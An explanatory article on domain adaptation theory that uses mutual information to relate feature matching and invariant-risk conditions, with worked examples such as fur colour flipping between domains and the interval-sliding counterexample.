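# Invariant Representations and Invariant Risks Under Distribution Shift

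## What do invariant features and invariant risks mean?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learns from and the data it receives in use. Most learning methods assume that both come from the same distribution, and accuracy often falls when they do not. Domain adaptation and domain generalisation are the branches of machine learning that try to limit this drop in accuracy. A common strategy in both is to look for an invariance, something that stays the same across distributions, and build the predictor on it. One candidate is the distribution of the features the model computes from its input. Another is the relation between those features and the label.

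Animal photographs are the stock example. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* that a commercial image tagger recognised cows on alpine pasture but missed or mislabelled them on beaches. They then measured the effect with camera traps, which are heat- or motion-triggered cameras fixed in one place, so the background barely changes between pictures. Their classifier, trained on images from ten locations, got 19.06% of animal images wrong at those locations and 41.04% wrong at nine new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. The rate at new locations was still more than twice the rate at the original ones, so the background probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

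Newer models have the same weakness. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested CLIP, a widely used model of images and text, on synthetic pictures of water birds and land birds. When every bird in the training set had the matching background, a linear classifier on CLIP's features averaged 62.4% accuracy but only 24.5% on the worst combination of bird and background. However, the background may not be the cause of such drops. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) examined a benchmark that sorts animal photographs into "easy" and "hard" sets. The hard photographs supposedly have unusual backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set, but the proportion attributable to the background was nearly identical in both.

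### The setup

*Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification* (He, Shen and Cui, 2019) introduced NICO, a dataset that labels each image with both its subject and its context, such as a dog on grass or a cat on snow. It has 19 classes, 188 contexts and nearly 25,000 images. *Learning Invariant Representations and Risks for Semi-supervised Domain Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues) later took eight of its animal classes and treated the grass and snow images as two domains. Two classes, such as dogs and bears, are enough to follow the argument. Grass is the source domain, where labels are plentiful, and snow is the target domain, where the model has to work.

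Li and colleagues describe the data as generated by drawing a domain index D, either S (source) or T (target), and then drawing an image X and its label Y from that domain's distribution. The probability of D = T only reflects the size of the target sample relative to the source sample. The model computes features Z = g(X), called a representation, and a predictor h turns them into a prediction h(Z). Because g receives only the image, any information about the domain in Z has to come from the image.

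In a neural network, Z is a long vector of numbers without obvious names. To keep the arithmetic short, the example here uses ear shape, fur colour and background brightness instead, with invented figures.

### Risk, entropy and mutual information

The risk of a predictor in a domain is its expected loss there. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. A model that makes ten mistakes per hundred grass pictures and forty per hundred snow pictures then has a source risk of 0.10 and a target risk of 0.40. Log loss is a finer-grained measure, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. With base-2 logarithms, which give the loss in bits, a model that gave the true label a probability of 0.8 has a log loss of 0.32 bits.

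Entropy measures uncertainty before any evidence comes in:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The entropy H(Y) is 1 bit when dogs and bears are equally common and 0.47 bits when there are nine dogs for every bear. The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty about the label that remains once the features are known. If 80% of animals with pointed ears are dogs and 80% of those with round ears are bears, then H(Y|Z) is 0.72 bits when Z is ear shape.

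That number is also the lowest average log loss that any predictor can achieve from ear shape. The Bayes-optimal predictor, which has the lowest possible expected loss given the features, achieves it. It is computed from the true distribution of Y given Z, and in the example it gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 whenever the ears are pointed. An overconfident predictor that gives the likelier animal a probability of 0.95 has an average log loss of 0.92 bits. Under a loss that only counts whether the answer is right or wrong, the Bayes-optimal predictor names the likelier animal and errs 20% of the time.

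Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another:

I(D;Z) = H(D) − H(D|Z)

Suppose grass and snow pictures are equally common, so the uncertainty about the domain D is 1 bit. Let Z be the brightness of the background, which is bright in 90% of snow pictures but only 10% of grass pictures. Knowing Z reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so I(D;Z) is 0.53 bits. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

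Conditional mutual information asks the same thing with a third variable already known:

I(D;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|D,Z)

The conditional mutual information I(D;Y|Z) measures how much information the domain D adds about the label Y once the features Z are known. Suppose the feature is fur colour, and pale animals appear equally often in photographs taken on grass and on snow. Of the pale animals, 90% of those on grass are dogs and 90% of those on snow are bears. Given only that the fur is pale, the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. Learning the domain reduces it to 0.47 bits, a saving of 0.53 bits. If the other half of the photographs show dark animals, and dark fur predicts the label in the same way in both domains, the average saving over all photographs is I(D;Y|Z) = 0.27 bits.

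### Kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the distribution of Y given X does not. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes it as biased sampling, where the chance that an example enters the training set depends on its input. For example, covariate shift would occur if most source photographs were taken at noon and most target photographs at dusk, but any given picture would have the same label in either collection. The same-label requirement is meaningful only for pictures that could occur in both collections.

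Label shift, in its broad sense, is any difference in class proportions between domains, so that I(D;Y) > 0. If half the animals on grass are dogs and nine in ten are dogs on snow, I(D;Y) is 0.15 bits. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) use the narrower classical definition, in which the class proportions change but the distribution of X given Y stays fixed. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives diagnosis as the natural example, because diseases cause symptoms and a disease can become more common without its symptoms changing. The grass and snow pictures don't meet this narrower definition at the level of pixels, since a dog on snow does not look like a dog on grass. For feature matching the broad sense is the useful one, because unequal class proportions cause problems whether or not the images within each class change.

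These types of shift can overlap. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that the input distribution is a mixture of the classes, weighted by their proportions. Every covariate shift therefore involves a change in the class proportions, in the distribution of inputs within some class, or both. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that covariate shift and classical label shift can both hold when the input fully determines the label.

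The distribution of Y given X can also change, which is called concept shift. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré) measures the whole difference between two domains as the mutual information, in bits, between the domain D and the pair (X, Y). This is the sum of a covariate part, I(D;X), and a concept part, I(D;Y|X).

### Which labels are available

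What a method can hope to do depends on the data it gets from the target before it has to perform there.

| Setting | Labelled training data | Target data during training |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised adaptation | Source domain | Inputs only |
| Semi-supervised adaptation | Source domain | Inputs, plus a few labels |
| Domain generalisation | Several training domains | None |

The semi-supervised experiments of Li and colleagues used labels for 1% or 5% of the target data. Domain generalisation is the hardest case to draw firm conclusions about. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) observe in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that, without any data from the test domain, a method must rely on the assumption that some regularity shared by the training domains also holds in the test domain.

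The settings also differ in what a researcher can check. Estimating I(D;Z) requires only images and a record of which domain each came from, while estimating I(D;Y|Z) also requires labels in every domain. In unsupervised adaptation, a researcher can therefore check I(D;Z) directly but not I(D;Y|Z). A few target labels allow a rough check of both. In domain generalisation, a researcher can check both among the training domains but neither in the unseen target domain.

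### Two conditions and their origins

Feature matching is the condition that Z is independent of D:

D ⊥ Z, or equivalently I(D;Z) = 0

This condition means that the features Z have the same distribution in the source and the target, so seeing only Z doesn't help anyone guess the domain better than its base rate allows. Background brightness, at 0.53 bits, is far from meeting the condition. Researchers call features that meet it an "invariant representation", and Federici and colleagues call the condition "independence".

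The idea reached neural networks through domain-adversarial training. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (Ajakan, Germain et al., 2014) trained a hidden layer to be informative about the label but uninformative about the domain. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova et al., 2015; journal version 2016) extended this to deep networks, training the features against a classifier that learns to distinguish source from target. The method needs no target labels, which probably explains much of its appeal.

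Both papers drew on theory by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, which bounds the target error by the source error, a distance between the two input distributions, and the lowest combined error that any single classifier could achieve on both domains. Ganin and colleagues acknowledged that the target risk can be low only if this last term is low, but still concluded that a predictor with low source risk will do well in the target once the domains are indistinguishable. That follows only if the last term stays small while the features change, and their training objective does nothing to keep it small.

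The invariant-risk condition concerns the label:

D ⊥ Y | Z, or equivalently I(D;Y|Z) = 0

Features satisfy what Federici and colleagues call sufficiency if, once the features are known, the domain gives no further information about the label. Ear shape is sufficient if the probability of "dog" given pointed ears is the same on grass and on snow, and likewise for round ears. Fur colour in the polar-bear example is not sufficient.

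It comes from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Their thought experiment has cows that mostly stand in green pastures and camels that mostly stand in deserts, so that a network can do well in training by sorting landscapes. Suppose, however, that the photographs come from two countries, and that 80% of the cows are on green pasture in one and 90% in the other. The link between cows and greenery is strong in both, but its strength varies, and this variation marks it as unreliable. Pooling the two collections would throw that clue away. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed instead to keep the collections apart and look for features on which one and the same classifier is optimal in each of them. (*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, a later paper, found that the practical, linear form of their method can miss the invariances that motivated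 it.)

They offered this as an alternative to feature matching, which they thought sometimes enforces the wrong kind of invariance. A feature that determines the label may be more common, or more variable, in one domain than in another, and matching would then penalise the model for using it.

The name "invariant risk" can mislead, because the condition is that the same predictor is optimal in every domain, and its risk can still differ between domains. Suppose that, on both grass and snow, 80% of animals with pointed ears are dogs and 60% of those with round ears are bears. Predicting "dog" for pointed ears and "bear" for round ears is then optimal in both domains. But if 90% of the animals on grass have pointed ears and only 10% of those on snow do, this predictor errs 22% of the time on grass and 38% on snow. Risk can also be equal without a shared optimal predictor. If pale fur indicates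 dogs in one domain and bears in the other, the optimal predictor from fur differs, but a coin toss between dog and bear is wrong half the time in both.

Li and colleagues combined the two conditions in a paper for the 2021 CVPR computer vision conference. They argued that neither condition alone is enough to close the accuracy gap between domains, and required both at once, which amounts to making the pair (Y, Z) independent of D.

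Neither condition requires accurate predictions, however. If g returned the same number for every photograph, the features would match perfectly, and if class proportions were the same in source and target, the invariant-risk condition would hold too. Yet the prediction would be no better than a guess from the base rates. Any guarantee of accuracy therefore needs a further requirement. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows that adding the obvious one, a small source error, to matched features still does not guarantee a small target error.

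## How does mutual information split the difference between two domains?

Feature matching and the invariant-risk condition each set a different mutual information to zero. The two quantities add up to I(D;Y,Z), which measures in bits how much the joint distribution of labels and features differs between source and target. This total can also be split into a part for class proportions and a part for the features within each class. Comparing the two sums shows which combinations of conditions are possible.

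### The chain rule

Suppose someone picks a photograph at random from the pooled grass and snow collections, and a player has to guess which collection it came from. The player starts with uncertainty H(D). Seeing the features Z lowers it to H(D|Z), and then learning the label Y lowers it to H(D|Y,Z). The total saving is the sum of the savings at the two steps:

H(D) − H(D|Y,Z) = [H(D) − H(D|Z)] + [H(D|Z) − H(D|Y,Z)]

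The first bracket is I(D;Z) and the second is I(D;Y|Z). The player could just as well learn the label first and see the features afterwards. The start and the end would be the same, so the total would be too, although the steps might differ in size. This gives the chain rule in both orders:

I(D;Y,Z) = I(D;Z) + I(D;Y|Z) = I(D;Y) + I(D;Z|Y)

Li and colleagues state the first expansion and call its terms "invariant representation" and "invariant risk". Replacing Z with the raw input X gives the split into covariate shift and concept shift that Federici and colleagues use. The derivation works for any number of domains, and *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (Dong, Gong and colleagues, 2024) applies it in that general case.

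In an example where the steps differ, ear shape is the only feature and each domain supplies half the photographs. In both domains, 80% of dogs have pointed ears and 80% of bears have round ones, but dogs make up half the animals on grass and 90% of those on snow. Learning the label first saves 0.147 bits, and the ears then add nothing, because each species has the same mix of ear shapes in both domains. In the other order, the ears save 0.045 bits, since 50% of the animals on grass have pointed ears and 74% of those on snow do. The label then saves the remaining 0.102 bits, because an animal with round ears has an 80% chance of being a bear on grass but a 31% chance on snow. So ear shape satisfies neither feature matching nor the invariant-risk condition, even though its distribution within each species is the same in both domains.

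### What the terms measure

The first term, I(D;Z), is the most that a domain classifier can learn about the domain from the features. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022) note in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* that the lowest average log loss achievable when guessing the domain from Z is H(D|Z). Guessing from the base rates alone gives a loss of H(D), so I(D;Z) is the best classifier's improvement over the base rates. The improvement from any trained classifier is only a lower bound on I(D;Z), because a better classifier may exist.

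The error rate of the best domain classifier gives a rougher estimate of the mutual information. *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026) links the two quantities when the domains are about equally common. If the error rate is e, standard inequalities put I(D;Z) between 1 − h(e) and 1 − 2e bits, where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. For example, if the best classifier errs 40% of the time, I(D;Z) is between 0.03 and 0.20 bits. Because this range is wide, a classifier's being close to chance is only a fairly loose indication of how well the features match.

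The second term, H(Y|Z) − H(Y|D,Z), has a similar interpretation for the label. It compares two predictors, one that uses only the features and one that also uses the photograph's domain. The first has a lowest possible log loss of H(Y|Z), and the second has a lowest possible log loss of H(Y|D,Z). The second can ignore the domain, so its lowest loss is never higher. The difference is how much the lowest loss rises when the domains share one predictor instead of each having its own. In the ear example, it rises by 0.102 bits per photograph. Li and colleagues base their training penalty on this difference, which they estimate by training both predictors on labelled source and target data.

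In the other expansion, I(D;Y) depends only on the class proportions, so the choice of features cannot change it. The last term, I(D;Z|Y), is zero exactly when each class has the same feature distribution in every domain where it occurs. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives a short proof. If Z is independent of D given Y, each domain's feature distribution for a class equals the pooled one, so the distributions are identical across domains. Conversely, if they are identical, the pooled distribution is their average and therefore equals each of them.

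These terms can all be positive at once. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) use the total and its four parts, computed on raw inputs, to measure shift in tabular data. They argue that methods usually assume one of the conditional terms is zero, and that a hidden variable affecting both the input and the label can make either term positive.

### Fur colour that flips between domains

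In the earlier fur example, only pale fur changed its meaning between domains. Here, dark fur does too. Each domain has 100 photographs, half of dogs and half of bears. Colour "agrees" with the label when a dog is pale or a bear is dark, which happens in 90% of the photographs on grass and 10% of those on snow.

| | Pale dogs | Dark dogs | Pale bears | Dark bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass (source) | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
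| Snow (target) | 5 | 45 | 45 | 5 |

Half the animals in each domain are pale, so colour alone doesn't help a player guess the domain, and I(D;Z) = 0. Half are dogs in each domain, so I(D;Y) = 0 too. A player who sees both the colour and the label can guess much better, because a pale dog comes from grass nine times out of ten, and so does a dark bear.

The conditional terms contain all of this information. The pooled collection has 50 dogs and 50 bears of each colour, so colour gives no information about the label and H(Y|Z) is 1 bit. Within either domain, the labels split 90/10 for each colour, so H(Y|Z,D) is 0.469 bits. The difference is I(D;Y|Z) = 0.531 bits. Swapping the roles of colour and label gives the same figures, so I(D;Z|Y) is also 0.531 bits, and both expansions give 0 + 0.531 = 0.531 bits.

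The best rule on grass is to call pale animals dogs and dark ones bears. It is wrong 10% of the time on grass and 90% of the time on snow. The features match perfectly across the two domains, so checking feature matching would not reveal this failure.

Hamman and Dutta (2024) give a version of this example without noise in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*. A hiring model approves only the qualified candidates from one group and only the unqualified candidates from the other. Neither the decision nor the qualification alone gives any information about the group, but together they identify it exactly. Hamman and Dutta call this synergy and show that the same synergistic information contributes to both conditional terms, so both can be large while the other two terms are zero.

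### Limits on the total and its parts

Since I(D;Z|Y) can't be negative, the total is at least I(D;Y), whatever the features:

I(D;Z) + I(D;Y|Z) ≥ I(D;Y)

If class proportions differ between domains, no representation can satisfy both feature matching and the invariant-risk condition, and this conflict also lowers accuracy. A constant feature, for example, matches perfectly but leaves I(D;Y|Z) equal to I(D;Y). In the ear example, the total of 0.147 bits equals the floor, so better features could not reduce it. If the class proportions are equal, the floor is zero. As Federici and colleagues point out, class-conditional matching then holds exactly when feature matching and the invariant-risk condition both hold, because a sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero.

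Rearranging the two expansions gives a second relation:

I(D;Y|Z) − I(D;Z|Y) = I(D;Y) − I(D;Z)

If training has matched the features across the two domains, so that I(D;Z) = 0, the violation of the invariant-risk condition is larger than the violation of class-conditional matching by exactly I(D;Y). When both domains have the same class proportions, I(D;Y) = 0 and the two violations are equal, as in the fur colour example.

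The total I(D;Y,Z) also cannot exceed I(D;Y,X), because Z is a function of X. Anyone who has the photograph and its label can compute the features, and so knows at least as much about the domain as someone who has only the features and the label. Computing features can therefore reduce the total difference between domains but cannot increase it.

Discarding information can still raise the second term. Federici and colleagues calculated this term for Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits tinted red or green. The label records, with 25% noise, whether the digit is five or above. Colour agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. With D marking training or test data, I(D;Y|Z) is 0.32 bits when the features include both colour and digit, 0.41 bits for colour alone, and zero for the digit alone. (They report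 these figures in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.) The digit adds nothing about the domain once the label and colour are known, so dropping it leaves the total at 0.41 bits and moves 0.09 bits from the first term to the second.

Their figures also show that the second term depends heavily on which domains D distinguishes. For colour, it is only 0.014 bits between the two training environments, so the training data contain some evidence that colour is unreliable, but not much.

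Features can't contain more information about the label than the input they come from, so the same ceiling can be used to check published estimates. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) reports estimates for C-MAPSS, a dataset of simulated jet-engine readings. Information about the domain falls from 0.82 for raw inputs to 0.28 for the proposed method, while information about the label rises from 0.22 to 0.66. That rise would be impossible if both label figures were exact and came from the same data. It probably reflects a change in how easily the estimator could find the information, or a difference between the original data and the data the method generates. Neither quantity measures I(D;Y|Z), so the improvement is compatible with a feature whose relationship to the label flips between domains.

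The second term cannot exceed H(D), so it is sensitive to sample sizes. If snow pictures make up 1% of the pool, H(D) is only 0.081 bits, and the second term in the fur example shrinks from 0.531 to 0.025 bits, although the grass rule still gets 90% of snow pictures wrong. A small value is therefore reassuring only if the target has a reasonable weight in the calculation.

The second term also cannot exceed H(Y|Z), because H(Y|D,Z) is never negative. Any predictor's average log loss is at least H(Y|Z), so if a predictor averages 0.1 bits on labelled data from both domains, the second term is at most 0.1 bits. With two classes, a pooled error rate of 2% also implies that the term is below 0.15 bits. A model that already predicts well in both domains therefore has little to gain from an invariance penalty on the second term. Good performance in the source domain alone does not limit the term,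 as the grass rule shows.

### The same conditions in fairness research

Algorithmic fairness researchers study the same three conditions, with a sensitive attribute such as race in place of the domain and the model's prediction in place of the features. They too call feature matching "independence" and the invariant-risk condition "sufficiency", and they call class-conditional matching "separation". Hertweck and Räz (2021), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, take these names from a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan and write each condition as a mutual information.

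The best-known dispute over separation and sufficiency concerned COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of re-arrest. As Hertweck and Räz recount, the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of black and white defendants who had the same outcome, and accused the tool of violating a form of separation. The company replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups, a form of sufficiency. Both claims turned out to be right. If sufficiency holds exactly, the chain rule implies that the violation of separation equals I(D;Z) − I(D;Y), the amount by which the scores contain more information about race than the outcomes do.

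Hertweck and Räz also added each quantity as a penalty during training on three standard datasets. Penalising violations of either independence or separation improved both, but there was no such mutual benefit between sufficiency and separation. So a method that reduces one term can't be relied on to reduce the others, even where no theorem rules out reducing them together.

### A lower bound on error

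The second term also limits how well any single model can do in both domains. Call a model's excess loss in a domain the difference between its log loss there and the lowest log loss possible there from the same input. Proposition 1 of Federici and colleagues is a bound on the sum of the two excess losses:

excess loss in source + excess loss in target ≥ I(D;Y|X) / (1 − α)

Here α is the probability of the rarer domain. The proof starts from the average excess loss, weighted by how common each domain is. This average is the sum of the best shared predictor's excess loss over the best separate ones, which is I(D;Y|X), and the actual model's excess loss over the best shared predictor, which can't be negative. The weighted average is therefore at least I(D;Y|X). Neither weight is larger than 1 − α, so dividing by 1 − α gives the bound on the plain sum. Dong and colleagues state the weighted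 version, which holds for any number of domains.

With equal weights and fur colour as the whole input, the bound is 2 × 0.531 = 1.06 bits. A predictor that always gives "dog" a probability of one half reaches it exactly, with an excess loss of 0.531 bits in each domain. A predictor that fits the grass pictures perfectly, giving the likelier animal a probability of 0.9, has no excess loss there and 2.54 bits on snow. Federici and colleagues warn about this case, in which a flexible model fits its training distribution exactly and all of the unavoidable error falls on the target. The bound can be very loose, however. If snow pictures are 1% of the pool, it drops to 0.025 bits, while the excess loss on snow of the predictor fitted to grass is still 2.54 bits.

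The bound holds even with better features, because a model that computes Z and predicts from it is still a model of X. But better features can change where the error falls. In the example, discarding fur colour removes the second term and cuts the excess loss on snow from 2.54 bits to 0.531, but adds 0.531 bits on grass.

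## How can features match perfectly while prediction fails?

In the fur colour example, the features match, but the rule learned on grass fails on snow because each colour indicates the opposite label there. Fur colour was the whole input, so the data already ruled out a single predictor that works in both domains. Matching can also create this problem when the original inputs do allow one perfect predictor for both domains, because a map g can turn them into matched features that allow none.

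### The constant map

A constant map returns the same number for every picture, so its features match across domains, but a predictor that uses them can only guess from the base rates. Zhao and colleagues point out that the match is perfect for any pair of domains and any measure of distance between distributions. If each domain has equal numbers of dogs and bears, every predictor that uses this map is wrong half the time in both domains.

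This failure is easy to notice, because the source has labels and the source error is 50%. Domain-adversarial training and its relatives minimise a sum of two terms:

source risk + α × distance between source and target features

The constant α sets the weight of the matching term. A constant map makes the second term zero but the first large, so training normally avoids it. This safeguard is weaker when the source classes are unbalanced. If 95% of the animals on grass are dogs, always answering "dog" gives a source error of only 5%. A more worrying example would make both terms zero.

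### Sliding two intervals together

Zhao and colleagues built an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are uniform on (−1, 0), with label 0 up to and including −1/2 and label 1 above it. Target inputs are uniform on (1, 2), with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 at or above it. A classifier that predicts 1 strictly between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, is always correct in both domains.

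Now let g add 1 to every negative input and subtract 1 from every positive one. This maps both domains to the uniform distribution on (0, 1).

| Input x | Domain | Label | Feature z |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | Source | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1.3 | Target | 1 | 0.3 |
| −0.2 | Source | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1.8 | Target | 0 | 0.8 |

In the source, the label is now 1 when z is above 1/2. In the target, it is 1 when z is below 1/2. Whatever answer a classifier gives for a particular z, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so for every classifier:

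source error + target error = 1

A classifier with a source error of 2% therefore has a target error of 98%, and lowering the source error raises the target error. A neural network could learn g, since g equals x + 1 − 2·max(0, x) + 2·max(0, x − 1) on both domains and max(0, ·) is a standard building block of neural networks.

The classical bound on target error still holds in this example, but only because its third term, the lowest combined error of any single classifier, rises from 0 to 1. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, proved that committing to one representation can only lower the distance between domains, as measured by the available classifiers, and can only raise the lowest combined error. Training reduces the distance without needing target labels, while the combined error can grow unobserved. Zhao (2026),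 in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the same warning for cases where the domain contains information relevant to the label, or where the two domains need different decision rules.

### The failure in bits

If the two domains have equal weight, H(D) is 1 bit. The sign of x determines the domain, so I(D;X) is also 1 bit. x also determines the label, so once x is known, the domain adds no information about the label.

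After g is applied, the feature z gives no information about the domain. Given z alone, the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Knowing the domain as well determines the label, which removes one bit of uncertainty.

| | Raw input X | Feature Z = g(X) |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the domain: I(D;X) or I(D;Z) | 1 | 0 |
| Left in the label: I(D;Y\|X) or I(D;Y\|Z) | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

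Matching moved the bit from the first term of the chain rule to the second. The total didn't fall, because the feature and the label together still identify the domain. For example, a point with z = 0.3 and label 0 must come from the source. The total could have fallen, since computing features can remove differences between domains.

The map g is one-to-one within each domain, so it discards only the domain. Federici and colleagues split target error into two parts, one from label information that the features lose and one from a mismatch between the predictor and the target's true distribution of labels given features. In the interval example the first part is zero, since anyone with target labels could fit a new predictor to the same features that outputs 1 below 1/2 and is always correct.

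Johansson and colleagues found a similar pattern in a trained network. They applied domain-adversarial training to handwritten digits and removed more and more digit classes from the target, and the target error rose steadily. They then froze the features and refitted only the final predictor, using target labels. It did almost as well as a model trained entirely on target labels. Most of the label information was still in the features, but the predictor learned from the source was reading it wrongly. (Removing classes also changes the class proportions, which cause trouble of their own.)

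### Covariate shift in the inputs can disappear in the features

The interval example satisfies covariate shift in X, since a single labelling rule covers both domains. In Z, the rule differs between domains. Johansson and colleagues explain the change with a formula, given here for inputs that take separate values:

p_T(y|z) = Σ p(y|x) p_T(x) / Σ p_T(x), summing over every x with g(x) = z

The probability of a label given a feature is the average of p(y|x) over the inputs that g maps to that feature, weighted by how common each input is in the domain. Even if p(y|x) is the same in every domain, the weights can differ, and then the averages usually differ too.

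In the fur colour example, suppose that all the pale animals are either Samoyeds, a white breed of dog, or polar bears. Anyone who sees the whole picture can tell the two apart, on grass or on snow. If Samoyeds make up 90% of the pale animals on grass but only 10% of those on snow, the probability of "dog" given pale fur drops from 0.9 on grass to 0.1 on snow, even though no picture's label changes.

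For arbitrary domains, covariate shift is guaranteed to carry over from the inputs to the features only if g is invertible, so that each feature value comes from a single input.

Making g invertible doesn't help much, however, because an invertible g leaves I(D;Z) equal to I(D;X), so the features can match only if the inputs already did.

### Two worlds with the same data

In the interval example, a better map g still adds 1 to source inputs but reflects target inputs, sending x to 2 − x. The features are again uniform on (0, 1) in both domains, but now the label is 1 above 1/2 in both. The total difference falls from 1 bit to 0, and one classifier labels every input correctly in both domains.

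The two maps score equally well on the training objective, because each gives zero source risk and zero distance. The reflecting map is arguably simpler, and a network might find it first. But if the target labels were reversed, with 0 below 3/2 and 1 above, the sliding map would work and the reflecting map would fail.

Both worlds have the same labelled source examples and the same unlabelled target inputs. Any map g therefore produces the same features in both, and a learner without target labels learns the same predictor. That predictor's target errors in the two worlds add up to 1, so its error is at least 1/2 in at least one of them. The covariate shift assumption doesn't exclude either world, since no input occurs in both domains.

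In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved a general version. They placed source points at odd multiples of a tiny step and target points at even multiples, so that any interval contains nearly the same share of the source points as of the target points. The source labels are all 0, while the target labels are either all 0 or all 1. For every learning method and every sample size, one of these two labellings gives a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. Covariate shift and a small distance between the input distributions therefore don't guarantee a low target error, and collecting more unlabelled data doesn't help.

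The argument also applies when only part of the target is unfamiliar. If 20% of target inputs fall in a region that contains no source inputs, the errors from that region in the two worlds add up to 20 percentage points, so the error is at least 10 points in one of them.

This is a worst-case argument, and it doesn't make the two worlds equally plausible. Johansson and colleagues discuss a benchmark whose source is plain handwritten digits and whose target is digits laid over colour photographs. A world in which a photographic background turns threes into eights is possible but not expected. The two sets of images don't overlap at all, yet earlier researchers reached over 80% target accuracy using unlabelled target images, compared with over 55% from source data alone and over 95% with target labels.

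Overlap removes the ambiguity in principle. If covariate shift holds and every target input also occurs in the source, the source labels determine the target labels. However, Ben-David and Urner (2012) showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings most of those examples can be unlabelled target inputs, so unlabelled target data can help once other assumptions have excluded the second world.

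A few target labels can also distinguish the two worlds. In the interval example, one is enough. If fur colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one world and 10% in the other, a majority vote over five labelled snow pictures picks the right world 99% of the time.

### Choosing the wrong variable

Johansson and colleagues give an example in which g simply selects one of two variables. Inputs are points in a square whose coordinates both run from −1 to 1, and the label is 1 when the second coordinate is positive. Source points fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and target points fill the other two.

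Each coordinate alone is uniform in both domains, so using either one as the feature matches the source and target distributions perfectly. Either one also predicts the source label without error, because the two coordinates always have opposite signs there. In the target they have the same sign, so the rule "answer 1 if the first coordinate is negative" is always wrong, while the rule "answer 1 if the second coordinate is positive" is always right.

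In this example, there is a representation that matches the domains and predicts the label perfectly in both. Johansson and colleagues show that such a representation must exist for feature matching to succeed reliably, but the example shows that its existence is not sufficient, because the data provide no basis for choosing it.

They also derive a bound on target risk with three parts. The first is the source risk, reweighted to resemble the target. The second measures how much of the target falls where source features are rare. The third compares the predictor's loss on target features when they are labeled as in the target with its loss when they are labeled as in the source. Only the first two can be observed without target labels. For the first coordinate, those two are zero and the third is 1, so the third accounts for all of the target error.

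The third part is zero if g is invertible, or if the information g discards matters equally for the label in both domains. Johansson and colleagues conjecture that this part is usually smaller when g is closer to invertible. If so, that is a reason to train features from which a network can reconstruct the input, although reconstruction wouldn't rule out the second world.

### When matching does work

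*Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) states as a lemma that if the features have the same distribution in both domains, and so do the labels given the features, then every predictor has the same risk in both. This holds because risk is an average over pairs of features and labels, and the two conditions together give those pairs the same distribution in both domains. A small source error then guarantees a small target error, but the second condition is an assumption that unlabelled data cannot confirm.

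A small distance between domains is also enough for adaptation if some available classifier has a low combined error on both. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes from the impossibility theorems that assuming covariate shift can't replace either requirement and is unnecessary when both hold. For learned features, the classifier must have a low combined error when applied to the output of g, and no classifier does in the interval example.

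Another approach is to restrict how the target can differ from the sources. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) assumes many source domains whose conditional distributions vary through only a few parameters, and a target that varies in the same way. Under these and further conditions, the unlabelled target inputs determine the joint distribution of inputs and labels. The source domains show how the relation between inputs and labels can change, so the assumptions rule out an arbitrary reversal of that relation in the target. Whether a real target follows the same pattern is still a matter of judgement.

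### Low domain information and high label information as a goal

Some recent work still treats matched, label-rich features as the target to aim for. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, Hongyu Cao and colleagues set out to minimise I(Z;E) and maximise I(Z;Y), where E is the operating condition or time period rather than a source-or-target index. On the simulated jet engines, a standard generative method falls between the raw inputs and theirs:

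| Method | I(Z;E) | I(Z;Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Standard latent diffusion | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Proposed method | 0.28 | 0.66 |

Across the other three datasets, they report that domain information falls by 35–65% relative to raw inputs and label information rises by 40–200%.

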